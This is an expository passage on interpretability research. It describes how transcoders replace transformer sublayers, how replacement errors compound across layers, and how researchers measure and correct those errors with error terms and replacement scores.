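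Transcoder features can detect concepts that single neurons miss. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never did. But the features that didn't match neurons also failed to match the original sublayer's derivatives, which describe how its output responds to small changes in its input. A feature can therefore detect a concept well without corresponding to a step in the model's computation.

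### Replacing every layer at once

Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether separately fitted transcoders compose, using a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and a loss of 2.71 nats. As in Ni and colleagues' module incubation, they trained each transcoder on the final predictions inside a frozen network, which in this case was the original model.

Replacing one sublayer raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 nats, depending on the number of active features. Replacing all four raised it by 0.56 to 0.99 nats, multiplying perplexity by 1.75 to 2.7. If the matching ends of the two ranges come from the same number of active features, the increase from replacing all four is 8% to 30% more than four times the increase from replacing one. Errors passed up from lower layers would explain the excess. Self-repair by the remaining original layers might also make a single replacement look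 better than it is.

Training all four transcoders together reduced the damage, but only when they were tested under the conditions they had trained in. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two versions. In one, every transcoder received clean inputs from a separate run of the original model. In the other, each received the residual stream as the transcoders below had changed it. The table gives the increase in loss with all four sublayers replaced.

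| Trained on | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Altered inputs | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

The transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of closely copying their own sublayers. If each had closely copied its sublayer, changing the source of the inputs would have made little difference.

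For example, suppose the first sublayer doubles its input and the second triples it, so the model multiplies by 6. Substitutes fitted jointly might multiply by 3 and 2. Their combined output is exactly right, even though each one describes its sublayer incorrectly. Putting the first substitute in front of the original second sublayer reveals the error, because the pair multiplies by 9 instead of 6.

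Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's own weight matrices into simple pieces that add up to the original, rather than fitting a different kind of function. They train the pieces so that the model's predictions are preserved when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. In the method's most accurate setting, loss rose by 0.32 to 0.42 nats across all three tests (one replacement, clean inputs and altered inputs). The method isn't fully reliable, since a long enough search still found combinations whose removal ruined the predictions. It also isn't local, because the pieces are trained together on the final output. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every piece of the query and key matrices had some weight in more than one head, which is weak further evidence of attention superposition.

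### When every part is readable but the account is wrong

Research on larger models has partly moved away from separate training. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, replaces the feed-forward sublayers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose layers are trained jointly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that replacing all the feed-forward outputs with those of cross-layer transcoders still changes a model's top prediction on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large text collection.

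Researchers therefore usually study one prompt at a time and correct the errors by hand. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes the standard procedure. For each sublayer and position, they compute

e = y − ŷ

on that prompt and add it to the transcoder's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their original values. The corrected model then reproduces the original exactly, but only on that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same in a diffusion transformer.

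The exact match doesn't measure the quality of the features. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because e would contain the whole output. A better measure is the replacement score, which *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines as the share of influence from the input tokens to the predicted token that passes through features and never through error terms. Letting layers share a total of 360 active features per token, instead of fixing the number for each layer, raised this score by 0.04 on 100 prompts.

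Another approach is to fit neighbouring layers to each other's features. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) first trains a transcoder for each layer. It then works backwards from the output, training each transcoder to predict the next layer's features while the later transcoders stay frozen. This gives the transcoders a common interface, but they are no longer trained independently.

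A high replacement score doesn't guarantee that the most important step is explained, because freezing the attention patterns removes any explanation of where the model attends. In an example from Jermyn and colleagues, a model answering a multiple-choice question has to choose which answer to attend to. With the attention frozen, a researcher could trace the chosen answer through clearly labelled features to the output and still not know why the model chose it.
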